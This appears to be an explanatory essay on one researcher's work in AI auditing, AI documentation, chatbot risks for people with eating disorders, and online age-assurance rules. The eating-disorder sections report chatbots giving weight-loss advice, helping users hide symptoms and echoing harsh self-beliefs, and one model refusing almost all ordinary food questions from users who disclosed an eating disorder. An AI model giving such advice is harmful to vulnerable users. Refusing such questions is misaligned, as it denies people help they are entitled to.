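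In *What Today’s AI Companies Can Learn from the Fall of Enron* (2024), an article for Tech Policy Press, Winecoff drew lessons for AI auditing from the financial audits of Enron, the energy company whose accounting fraud came to light in 2001. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million in 2000 alone, and staff from the two firms celebrated birthdays in the office and went on holiday together. Winecoff worries that AI companies will pay for "audit washing", meaning reviews that fail to identify serious problems. She wants auditors to keep a personal and professional distance from the companies they audit, and companies to let them examine the algorithms, the data and how the organisation manages risk.

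The Enron example is less helpful to her case for standards, because financial auditing already had professional standards when Andersen audited Enron. Farley and Lansang (2025), in *AI Auditing*, also draw on financial auditing, and argue that governments should require AI audits by professional auditors. But Enron already had professional auditors, as the law required. Common standards would make bad AI audits easier to recognise, but auditors would still depend on their clients for future fees.

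Winecoff argues more broadly that organisations, more than bad individuals, produce failures like Enron's. Enron's 1998 annual report listed "respect" and "integrity" among the company's values, yet employees who raised concerns about the accounts were ignored or faced retaliation. She thinks AI companies risk similar failures if they publish principles without putting them into practice. She recommends that they protect internal critics, reward work on risk in pay and promotion, and give risk teams enough authority to change products. She also advises them to hire people from outside their own social and professional circles, because Enron's shared ideology helped hide the company's weaknesses.

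She told the Siegel Family Endowment that Enron's failure came less from a master plan than from many small unethical and illegal steps. She doubts that other people in the same jobs would have behaved differently, which would mean that not hiring evil executives wouldn't have solved the problem.

One objection is that this lets individuals off too lightly. People at Enron committed fraud while some of their colleagues objected, so the organisation didn't make everyone act alike. Winecoff accepts that individuals matter but thinks the way the organisation operates is the bigger problem. She also thinks incentives can't explain everything, because people from junior staff to heads of companies often act against their own, but she considers financial incentives very important. She rejects the idea that ethical practice is always good business, and wants regulation where companies' incentives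 won't fix the problem.

This is sensible, but one company can't show that organisations matter more than individuals. Winecoff chose Enron because it failed, and she doesn't compare it with companies that had a similar culture and survived. The two explanations are also hard to separate, because if Enron was an echo chamber by design, as she says, individuals must have designed it. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) covers a wider range of cases, including Chernobyl, Bhopal and the Challenger space shuttle. In these disasters the dangers were well known beforehand, but social, political and economic factors kept people from acting on them. That supports Winecoff's view, although these cases all ended badly too.

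### Does documentation help?

AI documentation means written records of an AI system's data, design, limits and intended use. A well-known form is the model card, a summary that accompanies a model. Auditors need these records because some facts, such as how a company reviewed a risk, don't show up in the software. In the Enron article, Winecoff mentioned that practitioners see documentation as unrewarded work and cut corners on it. Later that year, she and Bogen studied documentation in more depth.

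In *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation*, Winecoff and Bogen (2024) analysed 37 proposed frameworks for documenting AI and 22 studies with evidence about how documentation works. (The paper's list seems to contain only 21 such studies, the same number as in their earlier version for CDT.) They presented the work in 2025 at CHI, a conference on how people interact with computers. They used abductive analysis, as in the startup study, but on publications instead of interviews. They found four ways documentation might improve governance and four kinds of obstacle.

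The simplest way documentation helps is by informing the people who use a model or dataset next. They can learn what the model or dataset is for, where the data came from and whether the law allows their planned use. But documentation takes time to write, and practitioners don't expect it to help their promotion much. Some copy text from another system's documentation or leave questions blank. Fewer than 30 per cent of public model cards contain evaluation results, and some public documentation gives the wrong licence. In one study, many non-technical practitioners couldn't identify a model's basic purpose from its documentation.

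Documentation might also help teams work together. Designers often prefer to talk to data scientists directly, so a short document can be useful just for showing them what to ask. This works less well when a company builds on another company's general-purpose model, because its staff may have nobody to ask. Winecoff and Bogen suggest that letting people try the model themselves could help, though a badly organised interactive document can overwhelm them.

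A third hope is that documentation will make people think about ethics. In one experiment, practitioners who had a description of the data were more likely to raise ethical concerns without prompting. Those without one often raised similar concerns once a researcher asked. Neither group found it easy to turn their concerns into a concrete plan. This suggests documentation works partly as a reminder, which is a useful but fairly modest benefit.

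Winecoff had already found in her interviews with AI ethics staff that even people with a plan may lack the power to carry it out. She and Bogen cite an ethnographic study in which data labellers understood that identity is complicated. Their organisation still defined race as a set of separate categories, because business demands largely determined how it documented data.

Finally, documentation might improve development as a whole. Engineers who have to justify their choices may choose more carefully, and a record of failed attempts can save the next team from repeating them. For this to work, documentation has to fit into the tools people already use, because practitioners make more errors and note fewer ethical issues when they have to use a separate one. Many would like to automate the process, but software can only fill in facts such as the size of a dataset, not the reasons for a decision,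 which are often what an auditor most needs. If a company automates the easy parts and neglects the rest, the most important information is likely to go out of date first.

The evidence for the obstacles to documentation is better than the evidence for its benefits. Winecoff and Bogen say that little research directly links documentation to better governance. They classified 26 of the 37 frameworks as having had only a feasibility test, in which someone filled in the form for a real or imaginary example, and four as having had no evaluation. Most of the empirical studies looked at a single point in time, so they can't show whether a company's practices improved. Winecoff and Bogen also chose publications for their relevance instead of searching by fixed rules, and they acknowledge that other researchers might have drawn different conclusions. Good records still plainly help an auditor, but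 how often companies produce them is a separate question.

Their review also found that organisations rarely prioritise documentation unless a regulator or a client demands it. In late 2026, legal requirements are still uneven. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to give some technical documentation to companies that build on them. But the EU has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028, according to The National Law Review's "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026). In the United States, Colorado, California and Texas have their own requirements, according to Partnership on AI's *Shaping AI Transparency Processes with NIST* (2026).

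NIST has also been drafting a documentation standard, with a universal template and "profiles" that adapt it to fields such as finance and healthcare. This is close to a compromise that Winecoff and Bogen discuss, in which a common format makes systems easier to compare and adjustable sections cover the risks of each use. They left to future research the question of how much a template can be adjusted before systems can no longer be compared.

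## How did her work turn to mental health and young people's safety online?

While still at CDT, Winecoff returned to eating disorders, which she had studied at Duke, this time to study how AI systems might harm people who have or could develop one. She wrote *From Symptoms to Systems* (Winecoff and Klyman, 2025) with Kevin Klyman, a Stanford University researcher who works on AI policy and uses of AI in mental health. They tried to identify what a good safety test would have to measure, and posted the paper in December 2025, ahead of the 2026 CHI conference.

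They begin with Tessa, a chatbot that the National Eating Disorders Association in the United States shut down in 2023 because it had started giving weight-loss advice to people who came for help with eating disorders. The association said it had commissioned a chatbot with a limited set of prewritten replies. The technology provider had switched to a generative model without the association's knowledge, and that model could write replies that no specialist had checked.

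### Fifteen experts and seven kinds of risk

Winecoff and Klyman interviewed 15 experts for 30 to 60 minutes each. Most were clinicians or academic researchers, and the others included a dietitian, an activist and two people who had studied online communities at the company Graphika. The interviewers asked what the experts knew about patients' use of AI and which uses worried them.

They used abductive analysis, as in the startup study. A surprising mismatch between safety tests and clinical knowledge prompted the analysis. The tests mostly check for output that openly promotes disordered eating, but clinicians see eating disorders as the result of many subtle influences that add up.

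Winecoff first labelled the transcripts. Some labels, such as "hallucination" (when a model makes something up), came from existing research. She added others when something new came up in the interviews, such as "co-rumination", in which a chatbot echoes a person's negative thoughts and helps to keep them going. After discussing the labels with Klyman, she went through the transcripts again and grouped related labels into seven categories. The two then sent their draft results to the experts, who checked their own quotations and commented on the interpretation. Winecoff and Klyman revised the analysis in response.

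These are the seven categories:

1. Generalised health advice: ordinary guidance on diet, exercise or weight.
2. Encouraging disordered behaviours: approval of clearly harmful practices, or practical help with them.
3. Supporting concealment: advice that helps someone hide symptoms from family or doctors.
4. Creating "thinspiration": images or text that glorify thinness or weight loss, which AI can tailor to the user's own appearance.
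5. Reinforcing negative self-beliefs: replies that agree with a user's harsh view of themselves or compare them with others.
6. Promoting excessive focus on the body: for example, a relaxation exercise that dwells on body parts the user already worries about.
7. Perpetuating narrow views: portraying eating disorders as something that only thin, young, white women have.

Generalised health advice is the hardest of these to catch, because the advice may be correct. Christine Peat, one of the experts, said ChatGPT might answer a question about losing weight with sound official guidance, but it cannot detect whether the person asking has an eating disorder. Another, Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, said such an answer may suit the general population but is "just wrong for this population." For example, a doughnut is a poor breakfast for someone with diabetes but might be the healthiest choice for someone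 with anorexia. People with anorexia may also treat information about a "normal" diet as a set of rules.

Clinicians can use a patient's tone, history and body language to work out why the patient is asking a question. If a patient asks why they need so many calories, a clinician may respond to the worry behind the question, while a chatbot tends to just answer it.

A general "self-harm" category misses this. MLCommons, an organisation that develops AI benchmarks, included eating disorders in its first safety benchmark, but only for content that encourages intentional self-harm. It explicitly left out dieting advice and negative body image, although both are well-documented risk factors. Most people who ask for a diet plan don't intend to hurt themselves, so a model could pass this test and still give the kind of advice that Tessa gave. Combining eating disorders with other kinds of self-harm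 also makes it hard to see how well a model's safeguards work for eating disorders. Some developers, such as Anthropic, have reported tests on disordered eating separately from those on suicide and self-harm.

The study is limited by how it recruited participants. Winecoff and Klyman began with their own networks, then asked participants to suggest others. Judging by the names in Winecoff's curriculum vitae, three of the 15 participants appear to be her earlier co-authors on anorexia research: Ashley Moskovich on the 2015 shyness paper, and Nandini Datta and Savannah Erwin on a 2018 paper about how people with a history of anorexia value social rewards. They are experts, but former colleagues are more likely than strangers to agree with each other.

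The researchers did not interview patients as such, partly because discussing these AI interactions might have harmed them, though one participant, the activist Sharon Maxwell, said she had gone undiagnosed for 19 years. Some experts knew little about AI, so the interviewers explained it or steered the conversation towards social media. Parts of the list are therefore informed predictions about chatbots more than observations of them. Winecoff and Klyman give examples from real systems but did not measure how often any of the seven problems occurs. The experts disagreed on whether weight-loss advice ever does more good than harm.

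Although ordinary advice can be harmful, Winecoff and Klyman describe how blocking a lot more of it can backfire. When Instagram restricted searches for some hashtags that promoted eating disorders, users invented new spellings, and the people who adopted them were more involved with the harmful material. Heavy moderation has also removed posts that people used for support during recovery, and some of those people felt erased. Erin McAweeney of Graphika warned that removing everything would take away "really important harm reduction content as well".

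The same is true of chatbots. Their privacy may appeal to people who find social situations difficult, a problem Winecoff had studied in women with anorexia. That privacy could help someone recognise early symptoms and consider treatment, or it could help them keep the illness going. The paper calls for safeguards that can tell these uses apart but doesn't propose a design. A system that monitored gradual changes in a person's thinking would also have to store more data about them, so some protection would reduce privacy.

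### What the 2026 tests found

Other researchers have since supplied some of the missing numbers. In *Safer for Whom?*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) turned the seven categories into a scoring scheme. They put 97 questions from an online eating disorder forum to three open-weight models, which anyone can download, asking each question alone and with 16 short biographies of the user. Another model, Claude, then graded the risk of each answer in every category.

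The models scored highest on not helping users hide symptoms and lowest on general advice and not encouraging disordered behaviours. High-risk answers were about twice as common when the question came without a biography. When the biography mentioned an eating disorder, average safety scores rose by 10 to 14 percentage points. This fits the experts' view that the models can respond more carefully but often fail to detect which users need it.

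The models also gave safer answers to users who said they had a low weight for their height. The gap between answers to low-weight and high-weight users was about 15 points for two models and 25 for the third. Heavier users who asked the same question therefore got less protection, as Maxwell and other experts had feared.

Claude's grades matched a clinician's 74 per cent of the time on a sample of answers. When they differed, Claude usually rated the risk lower, so the real results may be worse. But only one clinician did this check, and Fitzsimmons-Craft is a co-author, so the study isn't fully independent of the experts behind the categories. The forum's questions also contain hints of illness, so they don't test the harder case, in which a vulnerable person's question looks like anyone else's.

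Pucci, Hemendinger and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to that case in *Food Noise & False Safety*. Some of their prompts said only that the user wanted to eat well and asked what to eat that day. A clinician on the team judged the advice unsafe in 7 of 23 replies from Llama, 7 of 22 from Gemma and 1 of 23 from Qwen. The models were small and fairly old, and the results rest on one clinician's judgement of 68 replies.

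When users said they had an eating disorder, Gemma flatly refused 94 per cent of otherwise ordinary requests, such as a question about whether they could eat butter. The clinician rated the refusals she reviewed as safe. But the team reports that clinicians advised that replies should balance safety with empathy, and a refusal seems a poor answer to someone with anorexia who is thinking about eating butter.

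Better-known systems have problems too. In *Generative AI for eating disorders*, Yim, Yoo and colleagues (2026) had clinicians review 100 replies to Reddit posts and found that all four AI models they used produced some harmful content. The company mpathic reports in *New AI Benchmarking Reveals Leading AI Chatbots* (2026) that leading models did worse on eating disorders than on suicide risk in longer conversations designed by clinicians. It discloses that it works for several of the AI developers whose models it may test. The models it names, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, are no longer the newest, so its results may not hold for today's best chatbots.

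### Checking ages at KGI

In March 2026, Winecoff joined KGI, which Georgetown University and the Knight Foundation had launched in 2024 to connect independent research with technology policy. In *Designing Technology Remedies* (2026), Peter Chapman, Alissa Cooper, Winecoff and five others drew lessons for lawsuits over social media and chatbots. According to Tech Policy Press, she now works on age assurance and on measuring harms related to online platforms.

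Age assurance is any method an online service uses to determine whether a user is old enough for the service or one of its features. The service might ask for a date of birth, check an identity document or bank record, estimate age from a photograph of the user's face, or infer it from how the person uses the service. KGI assessed the technology in January. In July, Winecoff and Cooper's *Age Assurance Rules* (2026) made 15 recommendations for officials who have to turn a general law into detailed rules.

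Because knowing a user's age doesn't protect anyone by itself, Winecoff and Cooper want age checks to come with specific safety duties, such as turning off notifications at night. They would hold the online service responsible even if another company checks ages on its behalf, because the service controls the features that may cause harm. They also advise policymakers against trying to stop every child from getting round the checks, because stopping them all would mean collecting more sensitive data, checking people repeatedly or restricting everyone's devices.

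They judge an age assurance system by how accurate it is, how well it protects privacy, how available it is to people who are old enough, and how hard it is to trick. No system can be best at all four. In an invented example, 900 adults and 100 minors try to use a service for adults. The service's face scan wrongly rejects 10 per cent of the adults and wrongly accepts 5 per cent of the minors, so 90 adults can't get in and 5 minors can. The service then offers everyone it rejected a second method, such as a records check, with the same error rates. If the two methods' mistakes are unrelated, only 9 adults remain locked out, but the number of minors who get in rises to about 10. The service also collects extra data from the 185 people it first rejected.

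Winecoff and Cooper would generally accept this kind of trade-off. They want services to offer several methods, because some people have no identity document and others can't complete a face scan. They also want rules to limit both kinds of error, for each method and for the whole system. The whole system needs its own limit because, in the example, each method wrongly accepts 5 per cent of minors, but together they accept nearly 10 per cent. The guide leaves the actual limits to regulators, so it doesn't settle how many adults it is acceptable to lock out in order to keep out one minor.

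People the system wrongly rejects should be able to appeal without handing over much more data. Where a law requires parental consent, parents should be able to give it through device settings or linked accounts, without proving who they are. Services should publish their test methods and results, including results broken down by demographic group, and a qualified outsider should verify them. Winecoff had asked AI companies for much the same standard of evidence while at CDT.

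The cost of all this testing could hurt competition by burdening small companies. The guide suggests that lawmakers could limit the duties to services that have many users or pose the greatest risks. This would also keep sensitive data away from small websites that may struggle to protect it, though some teenagers would probably move to services with no checks. A companion brief, *Assigning Responsibility for Age Assurance* (Winecoff and Cooper, 2026), considers how to divide responsibility among the companies involved.

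### New York's rules and the Meta settlement

In September 2026, Winecoff reviewed the final rules for New York's SAFE for Kids Act in the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *As Age Assurance Moves Into Practice*. The 2024 act limits "addictive" social media features for young users, and the state's Attorney General had released the final rules on 28 July 2026.

She thought the rules were a solid foundation. They set accuracy standards for each method, require yearly certification by outsiders and let users appeal. A company that accepts government identity documents must generally offer another option. If every method gives an inconclusive result, the user counts as an adult unless the company actually knows otherwise. That protects adults whom the technology can't classify, but it could let in a teenager who manages to make every check inconclusive.

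Her main criticism is that the rules limit how often a method may mistake minors for adults but not how often it may mistake adults for minors. A company can therefore comply while using a method that turns away many adults. The rules also lack standards for the whole system, and neither the certification reports nor the companies' own evaluations have to be public.

She also objects to a requirement that systems detect 98 per cent of attempts to get round them, because the result depends on which tricks the testers try. A system that catches every simple trick and misses every clever one would score 98 per cent if 2 per cent of the tricks were clever, but 50 per cent if half were. Winecoff would replace the number with a duty to take appropriate steps against the most common tricks. That is more sensible as measurement but harder to enforce, since a company can argue about what is "appropriate".

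In August 2026 Meta agreed to settle a lawsuit that a group of states had filed in 2023 over young people's use of Facebook and Instagram. Fortune (2026) reported that the terms include a default limit of two hours a day, a block from midnight to 6 a.m., stronger age checks and five years of independent auditing, and that the deal still needed a court's approval. The auditor can take concerns directly to the states. Meta has to produce a plan to correct any material weakness the auditor finds, but the auditor's other recommendations are "non-binding", Tech Policy Press reported.

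Chapman, deputy director of the Knight-Georgetown Institute, and Winecoff responded with a brief called *After the Settlement*. It makes nine recommendations for independent oversight, focused on whether the settlement measurably reduces risks to young people, according to the institute. That is harder to establish than whether Meta has done what it promised. An auditor might confirm that every known teenager's account has the two-hour limit without learning whether teenagers sleep better, have opened adult accounts or have moved to another app.

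The settlement may make it difficult for outsiders to find out. Meta can leave information it considers confidential or proprietary out of public reports, according to Live Science's *The Meta settlement is a start*. In a statement from the Knight-Georgetown Institute, Chapman welcomed the settlement's default time limits but objected that feeds designed to hold attention would stay on unless young people changed the setting.

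### The case against age checks

Some critics object to age assurance however well it works. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that Meta can't identify minors without collecting information about every user, and that this threatens adults' ability to use the internet anonymously. It adds that a federal appeals court had blocked a California law restricting minors' access to like counts, and that states shouldn't use a settlement to get around the Constitution. But the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says the same free-speech objections don't apply to the settlement because Meta agreed to it voluntarily. That may help the settlement survive in court, but it doesn't resolve the concern about anonymity.

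Tech Policy Press' *Age Verification in the United States* reports that the Open Technology Institute's first recommendation is to look for alternatives to age checks. The Institute thinks a mix of other measures may protect young people, and users in general, more directly. For instance, a safer design for everyone would not require anyone to prove their age.

To address the privacy objection, Winecoff and Cooper would allow only services with a legal duty to act on a user's age to receive it. Services would have to delete data collected for the check once they no longer needed it, and couldn't use it for anything else. The guide also recommends zero-knowledge proofs where they suit the system. These are cryptographic methods that let someone prove they are over 18 without revealing their name or date of birth. These proofs would reduce the damage from leaks and tracking, but someone would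 usually still have to establish the person's age first.

The guide covers free expression in less depth. Offering several ways to check age, allowing appeals and limiting false rejections would help adults who are entitled to use a service, but these measures don't settle which material or features a teenager has a right to access. Winecoff and Cooper acknowledge that age checks burden everyone, but they wrote for officials who already have to carry out a law. Someone who believes adults shouldn't have to prove their age to read or speak online would still object to a system that followed all 15 recommendations.
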